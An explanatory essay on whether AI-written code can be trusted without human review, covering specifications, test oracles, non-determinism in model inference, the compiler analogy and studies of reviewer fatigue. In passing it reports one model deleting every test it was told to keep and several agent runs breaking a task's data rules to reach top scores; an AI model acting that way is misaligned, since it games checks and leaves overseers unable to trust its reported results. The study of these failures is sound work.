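# Whether AI-generated software can be trusted without human review, and what verification would require

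## What it means to accept code that nobody has read

AI-generated software is code that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, writes in response to a request. A *coding agent* is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. Coding agents now produce code faster than people can read it. Some programmers have therefore stopped reading it and rely on tests and other automatic checks to decide what goes into the product. Others think a person should still read the code before anyone depends on it, or at least the parts where a mistake would be serious.

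### From request to release

A language model only produces text. It becomes a coding agent when it is wrapped in software that acts on that text. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, compares this arrangement to an onion in the company's 2026 podcast episode *What is harness engineering?*. The model is in the middle, and the layer around it is a *harness*, which supplies standing instructions and tools for reading, editing and searching files. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one such harness. Programmers also use the word for the further layer of tests and rules that a team builds around its agent.

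Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a discount for large orders. The agent searches the shop's code for the place that computes prices, reads the files around it, edits them and runs the program. If it gets an error message, it revises the code and runs it again. The developer will probably also want tests, which are small programs that call the new code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, recommends having the agent write the tests first, confirm that they fail, as they should before the feature exists, and then work on the code until they pass.

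The AI produces a proposed change, which is a list of lines to add and delete. The change becomes part of the product only when a person or an automatic rule *merges* it into the team's shared code, and it reaches users only when the team releases that code.

Teams have traditionally relied on *human review*, in which a person reads a code change before the team accepts it. *Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as someone reading what you wrote and making sure that it is clean, fast, understandable and well tested. The "you" in that description is a human author. When people typed their own code, the author had gone through every line even if the team skipped review. If an agent writes the change and the team skips review, no one has read it.

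### One discount, four terms

The shop's rule is "Orders of $100 or more get 10% off." That sentence is a *specification*, a statement of what a program must do, in ordinary language or formal logic. The agent writes a function that takes the order total and returns the price to charge. If the total is greater than 100, the function multiplies it by 0.9; otherwise it returns the total unchanged.

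The agent also writes two tests, which check that an order of $50 costs $50 and an order of $200 costs $180. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a program's output in a test is right. Here it is the two expected prices, which someone or something had to work out from the specification. The team's *acceptance rule*, the condition a change must meet before it is merged or released, is that all tests pass. Both tests pass, so the change is merged. The next morning, a customer with a basket of exactly $100 pays $100 instead of $90, because the specification applies the discount to orders of $100 or more and the code applies it only to orders greater than $100. This is an *escaped defect*, meaning one that passed every check and reached a user.

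A careful reader might have caught the error. A third test, with an order of exactly $100, would also have caught it if the test's expected price was right. But if the agent misread the rule when it wrote the function, it may misread the rule again when it writes the test and put down $100 as the expected price, so that the wrong code passes. An article that Fowler (2026) introduces in *Recent Changes* calls automated testing problematic when agents write both the production code and the tests.

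Checking the code also cannot resolve questions that the specification leaves open. Ten per cent off $100.05 leaves $90.045, and the shop cannot charge half a cent. The specification does not say whether to round up or down, whether the discount covers shipping, or whether it combines with a coupon, so two programs could give different answers and both comply with it. Someone has to ask the shop before a reviewer or a test can determine which answer is right.

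Fowler (2026), in *Fragments* for 29 April, quotes a practitioner who says that working with agents changes the meaning of "verified". The word used to mean "read by you", but now it has to cover checks by tests, type checkers (programs that reject operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a price to a name) or other automated gates, with human readers kept for the places where judgement matters. The acceptance rule therefore remains, but having a person read the code has become an optional part of it.

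### How much code this concerns

The two most quoted figures come from companies that sell coding agents and measured their own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, reports that AI was generating 75% of Google's new code as of April 2026. That share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

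Anthropic counted the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers this count conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include files that no human typed either. Its executives' higher public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that estimate. Pichai does not explain how his figure was measured.

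Elsewhere the shares were lower when last reported. Fortune (2026) noted in January that Microsoft's chief executive had given a figure of about 30% in April 2025 and that Salesforce had given a similar one. It also cited a study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, at about 29%. The *Science* figure is the only one that does not come from a company describing its own work. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) adds that Meta was aiming for levels like Google's by the middle of 2026.

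None of these numbers measures how much code went unread. Pichai's 75% is code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The corresponding phrase in Google's October 2024 earnings statement was "reviewed and accepted by engineers" (Google, 2024). A change of wording between two corporate announcements is weak evidence of a change in practice. But engineers can approve a change without reading it, and neither company reports how often its engineers do so.

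The volume of code shows the pressure on reviewers more clearly than percentages do. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. With the same increase, a team whose reviews took an hour a day in 2024 would now need eight hours to review with the same care at the same speed. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes before they merge. Code volume is also growing outside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

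### The positions

The argument became a public quarrel in July 2026, after a post by Robert C. Martin, who has programmed since the 1960s and wrote the widely read manual *Clean Code*. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) describes the two camps that formed, one insisting on reading every line and the other calling reading code a bad habit. Kindel, a programmer since 1981, sided with Martin.

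*Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reproduces a post of 23 July in which Martin announced a strategy "to not read any of the code written by my agents". He argued that reading it would lose him the productivity that agents offer. Instead, he placed the agents under what he called extreme constraints, including unit tests, which check small pieces of a program; tests in Gherkin, a stylised English for describing how a program should behave; and mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code to see if the tests detect them. He wrote that code that had survived all this gave him very high confidence. He also likened unread agent code to the unread output of a compiler, a comparison discussed in the next section.

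Martin changed his mind about needing a harness, but not about his decision to stop reading the code. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes a 19 August post in which he was still describing hard work, done "even though I barely look at the code". *Fragments* for 16 September (Fowler, 2026) reports that he had since concluded that the agents had improved so much while he was building his harness that he no longer needed it, and that perhaps nobody needed more than a very loose one.

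He gave up the constraints, then, and that changes his case more than going back to reading the code would have. In July his confidence rested on tests and on code that passed them, both of which someone else could in principle inspect. Without the tests, or with far fewer, it has to rest on his experience of how the agents usually perform, which outsiders have little means of judging. Fowler, who followed the posts for months, found them "frustratingly light on detail".

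In *I still care about the code* (2025), Böckeler argues that code needs attention in proportion to risk, which depends on the impact of a failure, its probability, and the likelihood that someone will detect it. She asks developers to imagine that they are on call for the application, and to consider at what point they would be comfortable deploying a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. Her own minimum is to keep up with the test code.

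On this view, the discount function and the function that charges the customer's card may deserve different treatment, even if the same agent wrote both. The essay dates from July 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then. But a better agent only makes mistakes less likely. It doesn't change the impact of a wrong charge, and whether anyone notices still depends on the checks around the agent. Martin's September remark, if right, therefore affects only one of Böckeler's three factors. Osmani's practice is close to hers. He still reads code, and deliberately chooses where to rely on constraints to check it.

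Seemann, a programmer and author, began with the obvious worry about how you can know that code is correct if you don't read it. He then dismissed this as a reflex, because reading was never foolproof. Programmers overlook off-by-one errors (the $100 basket is a similar mistake) and code that changes data it shouldn't. He grants that some research ranks code review among the more effective ways of finding bugs, but defects still get past it. Test-driven development, his preferred method, fails most often because nobody thought to write the necessary test. Human programmers were never perfect, so he doesn't require perfection from a process in which nobody reads the code. As with self-driving cars, it only has to be better than the human process, and he sees "no inherent barrier" to that.

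This is a good answer to anyone who rejects unread code merely because some defects will escape. It does not show that any existing process passes the test, and Seemann does not claim that one does. To show that, a team would need to compare the rates of escaped defects for both processes on comparable work, and decide whether to measure them per change or over a period of time, for example. If agents halve the number of escaped defects per change while the team ships eight times as many changes, each change is safer than before, but users meet four times as many defects. Seemann's comparison depends on whether that counts as better than the human process, and the analogy with cars does not settle this.

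Advocates of formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs as mathematical objects, want to use proof instead of reading the code. Somebody states the discount rule in logic (for every total of at least 100, the price is nine-tenths of the total), and a proof-checking program determines whether the code obeys it for every possible total, whereas a test would try only a few. The faulty function above would fail at once. People must still judge whether the rule is the one the shop wanted.

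### Three questions that tend to run together

People disagree about whether to accept unread code partly because they treat three questions as one: whether the code is correct, whether anyone has reason to believe it is, and who is responsible if it is not.

Code can be correct even when nobody has grounds to believe it is. That would have been the case if the agent had happened to write "at least 100" and the team had merged the function without testing or reading it. In the original story, the team had some grounds, two passing tests, but the code was wrong. Better grounds make that outcome rarer, but without a proof they don't rule it out, and even a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

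Martin's posts are about grounds for confidence. His "very high confidence" is a state of mind, which the constraints, or later the agents' record, may or may not justify. Even a perfect record of correct code would not settle that question for an outsider who couldn't see the record. Seemann's comparison with human programmers concerns correctness, specifically how often code is incorrect. He treats responsibility separately, and suspects that a court would hold whoever signed off on the release responsible, rather than the language model. Among Böckeler's factors, probability concerns correctness, detectability concerns grounds, and impact determines how strong the grounds should be.

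These distinctions were easy to miss when people reviewed code, because the same reviewer found some of the defects, gained a reason to believe the rest of the code was sound, and took responsibility for approving it. A team that stops reading code has to replace each of these separately, and it can easily replace one and assume it has replaced all three. Suppose the shop also requires an engineer to approve every change. An engineer with forty changes waiting can approve the discount function without opening it. The shop then has someone to hold responsible for the mistake on the $100 basket, but its chance of catching that mistake hasn't changed.

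## Whether non-determinism is the real problem

Most of the evidence suggests that *non-determinism*, the property that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, is not what makes AI-generated code hard to trust. Martin compared unread agent code to the output of a compiler, the program that translates what a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. Almost nobody reads those instructions. The usual objection is that compilers are deterministic and language models are not. If the online shop sends its request for a discount function twice, it may get two different functions. Several critics of the compiler comparison think this objection is wrong to assume that such variation is what makes the code hard to trust.

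### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same request should always produce the same text. Users can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer the setting.

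In practice, the text varies even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes this to how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

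A model's probabilities come from a huge number of such sums. To use its hardware fully, a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines their partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. As a result, the shop's request can get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other people are using the server at that moment. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

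Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result every time, to the last bit. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given for varying outputs, that cores finish in an unpredictable order. The arithmetic repeats exactly as long as the batch stays the same size, but it is not *batch-invariant*, so the result for one request can depend on how many others the server handles alongside it. The company rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order.

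It then sent a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The ordinary software produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 completions were identical.

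The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the better of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the fix and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. They also let users supply a *seed*, a number that determines the random picks, so the output repeats even at higher temperatures. Providers could therefore remove the first two causes of variation, random sampling and server load, if customers were willing to pay for it.

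Neither fix helps if the provider changes the model. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, while the model kept its name. That model is long out of date, but providers still change models without renaming them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed their agent versions and model names but could not control which build of a model the provider ran.

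Announced updates can also change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) gave models a set of tests to keep in the code they wrote. Claude Haiku 3 kept them, Haiku 3.5 deleted every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them.

Small changes in the request also affect performance, although this is not strictly non-determinism, because the input has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites experiments in which changes to spacing, punctuation or letter case substantially shifted performance without altering the request's meaning.

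The Turbulence benchmark tests whether models can still solve a task when its details change. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, wrote 60 programming exercises with blanks in them, such as a function that sums the even numbers in a list from one position to another. They filled the blanks in 100 ways and gave each version to 22 models, five times at temperature zero and five times at the default. A programmer who can sum from position 1 to 8 can also sum from 100 to 200, but every model solved some versions of an exercise and failed others. Even the best, which typically got over 95% of an exercise's versions right, did far worse on 9 to 14 of the 60 exercises. At temperature zero, some models repeated their correct answers more reliably, but accuracy barely improved. The models date from 2024, and current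 ones would probably do better on exercises this simple.

### How much the code varies

In the first systematic study of the problem, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 829 programming problems from three collections and requested five programs for each. At the default temperature, all five programs failed to agree on the output of even one test for 48% to 76% of the problems, depending on the collection. At temperature zero, the range was 18% to 44%. In the hardest collection, however, this greater consistency did not make the programs more correct. They passed an average of 16% of tests at the default temperature and 15% at zero.

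Coding agents have more room to diverge, because each step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents built on three open models 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. Over ten runs through the benchmark, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, and it lowered the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

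In one pair of runs at temperature zero, an agent had to add a method to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it looked only in a file whose location it had assumed, and put the new method where it broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

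Newer measurements show the same thing. *WatchPoint* (2026) found that 113 of 980 coding tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. Averages can hide such changes. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times and got overall scores that varied by only about one point in 100, yet 16 of its 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. A team that asks for one discount function gets the result of a single run, which can be wrong even if the average score is stable.

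There is less evidence for the leading commercial models. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated its web-development test three times. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hardly changed, while those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 varied about six times as much. These scores are again averages, here over 32 applications, so we can learn little from them about how often the result for any one application changed.

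### The case against the compiler comparison

Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* presents the optimistic view that models that write code will sooner or later be as reliable as compilers, whose machine instructions programmers no longer check. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, rejects this. It credits compilers with determinism and *semantic preservation*, which means that they change the form of a program without changing what it does. Programmers who moved from machine-level code to languages like C gave up some control but kept both properties. Böckeler objects on similar grounds in *I still care about the code*. She argues that a compiler turns structured input into repeatable, predictable output, whereas a language model infers what the user probably wants.

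Trail of Bits tested its claim on an input that contained no vague English. It asked three leading models to translate a small C function, which adds one to a whole number, into Python. C stores the number in a fixed amount of space and does not define what happens when the result no longer fits, so the program might crash or produce a wrong number. Python allocates more space for the larger number. None of the models pointed out this difference.

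This is a good example of an unnoticed change of behaviour, but non-determinism didn't cause it, because all three models wrote the same Python function. The behaviour changed because the models lacked information about what the C programmer had relied on. One could even defend the translation as correct, since C permits any behaviour in the disputed case. The example therefore supports the company's point about meaning but not its point about determinism.

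In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Van Doren distinguishes the two properties with a thought experiment. A compiler must decide which values to hold in which registers, the processor's storage slots. If it decided at random, every compilation would give different machine code, but every version would still do what the source code says, so programmers could go on ignoring the output. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, programmers would have no more reason than they have now to ship its code without reading it.

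Van Doren argues that the important difference is that programming languages have *semantics*, a definition of what each construct does, and prompts don't. The Java specification is 892 pages long, and if a compiled Java program departs from it, the compiler has a bug that someone can fix. When a model writes a discount function that the shop didn't want, there may be no such bug to fix. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, adds that a production compiler is the work of a software community as well as a piece of code. That matters for trust because a bug that one user reports can be fixed for everyone.

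Van Doren goes too far when he says that there is no way to have confidence that a prompt will produce correct behaviour. If an agent has written a thousand similar functions and nearly all were right, that is some evidence that the next one will be. Martin had come to rely on this kind of evidence by September. But it is statistical, and it weakens whenever the new task differs from the old ones or the provider changes the model. Compiler users can also rely on a language definition that covers programs nobody has written yet, and a few compilers have been proved to follow theirs.

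Alperen Keles, in the February 2026 post that Eline was answering, asks whether the difficulty would disappear if a model made no mistakes and always returned a reasonable implementation of the request. A request for a note-taking app would still fit a great many programs. Someone has to decide what data to store, how to handle errors and how much security is enough, and the model makes whichever of these decisions the user doesn't. Keles grants that people have always written vague requirements, but a model turns them directly into running software, so the user may not notice which decisions it made. How to round the shop's half cent on an order of $100.05 is one such decision. A deterministic model would round it the same way every time, but the shop might have wanted it rounded the other way.

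If that is right, making requests precise would help much more than making models deterministic. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) proposes a domain-specific language, a small language with defined meanings for one subject. The model helps to build the language and then translates ordinary English into it. For the shop, the language might require every discount to have a threshold, a rounding rule and a rule for whether it combines with coupons. Van Doren and Böckeler both recognise that the more exact the input becomes, the more it resembles a programming language and the less the user gains from writing in English.

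### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Haldar answers the critics differently in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, arguing that engineers have always built dependable systems from undependable parts, and that computing does so through layered design and error handling. Much of the timing inside computers is unpredictable, such as when a program clears unused memory or which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first, but users rarely notice. He would treat language models the same way, with detailed specifications, tests and feedback.

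The example of the garbage collector, which frees unused memory, shows that non-determinism alone does not disqualify a component. But a garbage collector can run at unpredictable moments because its designers know exactly what must stay the same whenever it runs. Haldar's method for checking code is to run it and compare the result with the intended outcome. This works only as far as someone has stated the outcome and the comparison covers it.

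Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored each result on a million flights that the agents never saw. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times, and scores typically varied more between identical runs than between combinations. This variation was useful, because keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than accepting the first. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, and those ten included the seven highest scores, so a team that chose by score alone would have picked a program that broke the rules. Checking for compliance as well would have let the team benefit from the variation.

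Repeatability is therefore separate from correctness, and all four combinations of the two occur. Two of the examples below come from Jacopin's experiment, in which models wrote a priority queue, a data structure that returns items in order of urgency.

| | Meets the specification | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same output every time** | Claude Sonnet 4 wrote identical code on every run, and it passed all the supplied tests (Jacopin) | A model with a fixed seed on a batch-invariant server writes "greater than 100" in the shop's discount function every time |
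| **Different outputs** | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six versions in ten runs, and all passed the same tests (Jacopin) | An agent solved the Django task in one run and broke the program in another (Bjarnason and colleagues) |

The left-hand column is weaker than it looks, because a program can pass 28 tests and still not meet its specification. The top right-hand cell is the one most likely to mislead anyone who takes consistency as a sign of quality. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which measures how well agents improve things like a program's speed, one agent scored exactly zero in all five runs, so it would rank first on consistency alone.

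### Randomness with a proven bound

Some algorithms use chance and still deserve a great deal of trust, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers. To test an odd number *n*, the program writes *n* − 1 as 2^*s* × *d*, where *d* is odd. It picks a random number *a* between 2 and *n* − 2 and raises it to the power *d*. It then squares the result up to *s* − 1 times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step. The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any remainder is *n* − 1.

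The number 25 is not prime, but whether the program rejects it depends on the base. Since 24 = 2³ × 3, the program cubes the base and then squares the result up to twice, taking the remainder after dividing by 25 each time. Base 2 gives 8, 14 and 21. The first is not 1 and none of them is 24, so the program correctly rejects 25. Base 7 gives 18 and then 24, so 25 wrongly passes.

A prime passes every round. For an odd number that is not prime, mathematicians have proved that at most a quarter of the possible bases let it pass a round. If the program picks a new base at random for each round, the chance that such a number passes *k* rounds is at most 4^−*k*, which is less than one in a trillion after 20 rounds. Two runs of the program may use entirely different bases, but the same bound applies to each.

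This argument does not apply to language models. "Prime" has an exact definition, but the shop's request leaves some cases open. Also, the bound of one quarter holds for every number that is not prime, whereas researchers can only measure a coding agent's failure rate as an average over some set of tasks, and the next task may be much harder than the average.

Repeated attempts therefore help less than one would expect from the average success rate. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have solved about 88% of tasks at least once, but the actual figure was 52.9%. The agent fails some tasks nearly every time, and further attempts at those mostly produce more wrong programs. Even when an attempt succeeds, someone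 or something has to identify it.

### What determinism does buy

Determinism is still useful, for example in *reproducible builds*. A build turns source code into the program that users install. If a build always gives the same result, down to the last bit, an outsider can repeat it and check that the installed program came from the published source. Van Doren's random compiler would make this check impossible, even though every program it produced would be correct.

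Determinism also helps with debugging. A programmer who can repeat a failure exactly can change one thing at a time until the failure goes away. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower. To repeat an agent's whole session, however, the files, the clock and anything the agent fetched from the internet have to be the same, in addition to the model being deterministic.

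Variation also means that it takes many runs to judge an agent by its record. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a difference of two percentage points between agents takes about nine runs of the full benchmark for each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36. If a team compares two agents after a single run of each, the difference it sees may be due to chance.

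Whether the agent would write the same code again often matters less in an audit after an escaped defect. Once the shop has merged the discount function, its text is fixed, and investigators can examine it regardless of how the agent produced it. If the session log was saved, they can also see which files the agent read and which commands it ran. Similarly, a test that the function passed on Tuesday still counts on Wednesday, as long as nobody has changed the code or the systems it depends on.

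That would no longer hold if the shop adopted a proposal Van Doren mentions, in which programmers keep only the specification and have a model regenerate the code for every release. Without determinism, each release could contain a different discount function, so the shop would have to recheck the price of a $100 basket each time.

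## What human review catches and what it misses

Neither an agent's track record nor the consistency of its output can show that a particular change is sound, so a person or a tool has to check the change itself. The oldest way is for another programmer to read it. A check's *detection rate* is the share of defective changes it catches. If a reviewer reads 100 defective changes and objects to 60 of them, the rate is 60%. How much a team loses by giving up review depends on that rate and on whether its other checks would catch the same defects.

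### Review as an inspection step

Michael Fagan of IBM turned code reading into a formal procedure in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A few colleagues study the code, then meet to go through it together and record every error they find. The programmer corrects the errors, and a moderator checks the corrections. A team can use the error records to estimate what share of errors inspection catches. If inspection finds 30 errors, and testers and customers later find another 20, inspection caught 60% of the known errors. The true rate is lower if some errors remain undiscovered.

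Most teams now use a lighter form of review, in which a colleague reads the change and comments on it or approves it. GitHub calls the proposed change and its discussion a pull request. An approval doesn't record how many defects the reviewer missed, so a team can't calculate its detection rate from approvals alone.

Researchers can directly measure the share of defects that reviewers catch by planting known defects in code and counting how many the reviewers find. They also need to include sound changes, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of this kind on AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes, but its reviewers were language models. The same test with human reviewers would measure how many defects they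 catch, which surveys and company records can't.

Code review does more than find defects. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed people at Microsoft and classified their review comments for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the comments dealt with defects less often than that would suggest. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept people aware of their colleagues' work and produced alternative solutions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists training newcomers as a benefit of review.

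Shared understanding of the code may matter more when an agent writes it, because the reviewer may be the only person who ever learns how it works.

### How many defects get through

Suppose a team produces 1,000 changes, of which 10% are defective, and its reviewer catches 60% of the defective ones. Of the 100 defective changes, 40 get past review. If the team then produces 3,000 changes of the same quality, 120 get past. If the extra reading also tires the reviewer and detection falls to 40%, 180 get past.

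| Changes | Defective (10%) | Detection rate | Missed by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 40% | 180 |

These percentages are assumptions, but whatever the real values are, the number of defective changes missed equals the number of changes, times the share that are defective, times the share of those that the reviewer misses. In the example, the number missed therefore rises four and a half times, although volume only triples.

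The reviewer would have to catch 87% of the defective changes to bring the number missed back down to 40. Better agents could also bring it down to 40, even with a tired reviewer who catches only 40% of defective changes, if 2.2% of the 3,000 changes were defective instead of 10%.

A threefold increase in code changes is realistic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. Total changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

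The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of changes to about 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but by the end was approving roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems. Still, reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close reading, with quick approvals and AI tools covering the rest.

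Reviewers can't catch defects in changes they never see, so detection falls as coverage falls. Suppose the company's reviewers caught 60% of the defective changes they looked at, and defects were equally common in the changes they skipped. They would then have caught 53% of all defective changes when they reviewed 89% of changes, and 41% when they reviewed 68%. Lower coverage alone would reduce detection to about the level assumed above for a tired reviewer. The loss would be smaller if the company reserved the riskier changes for human review.

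### More approval, fewer comments

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of reviewer fatigue in 11,429 reviews of agent-written changes to public GitHub projects, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last tenth, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

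Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for this is habituation, in which people who have approved many changes without trouble start approving by reflex. They reason that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so general leniency does not explain the pattern. The agents' changes were not getting smaller either.

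That last step is weak. People usually check a trusted colleague's work less closely, but better code also leaves less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Reviewers may have caught a smaller share of the defects, or there may have been fewer defects to catch.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that people wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of proposed code over time, in more than 2,000 code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. This suggests that they were paying less attention. But about 80% of the changes without traces of AI use still got a formal review from someone other than the author, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically somewhat lower for changes with such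 traces.

Studies have produced conflicting evidence on how often people review agent-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14% or so that is normal for human-written changes.

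Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written changes in their sample, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. That developer is only partly independent. Someone who asked for a discount function but didn't write it can check whether the code does what they meant, but they are unlikely to notice what they forgot to ask for, such as a rule for rounding half a cent.

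### Code that looks right

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Yet 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code, so at least a fifth reviewed it this carefully despite believing that line-by-line review could not keep up. Among respondents, 55% had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or spread over many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so they don't represent developers in general. They also reported how hard they found reviewing, not how many defects they missed.

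Faulty code that looks plausible is hard to catch because reviewers use appearance as a clue to whether the author understood the task. When a person writes a confused function, muddled names and missing explanations often reveal the confusion. An agent can write tidy code with sensible comments even when it has misunderstood the task.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming problem, some with AI-written comments and some without, and measured how closely each programmer's submission resembled the AI's. Programmers took over more of the AI's code when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise, although comments do not affect what a program does. This suggests that experience does little to protect programmers from being persuaded by the text around the code. It does not show that comments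 lead people to accept wrong code, since a good comment can help a reader see that the code is right.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and the code was either simple or complex and labelled as written by a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

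That result doesn't prove that labels never matter, but it gives a team little reason to expect reviewers to catch more when a change is marked as AI-written. Keeping changes simple looks more promising, but agents may be making that harder. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored change after the mandate had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. A longer change isn't necessarily more complex, but reviewers also find defects more effectively in smaller changes.

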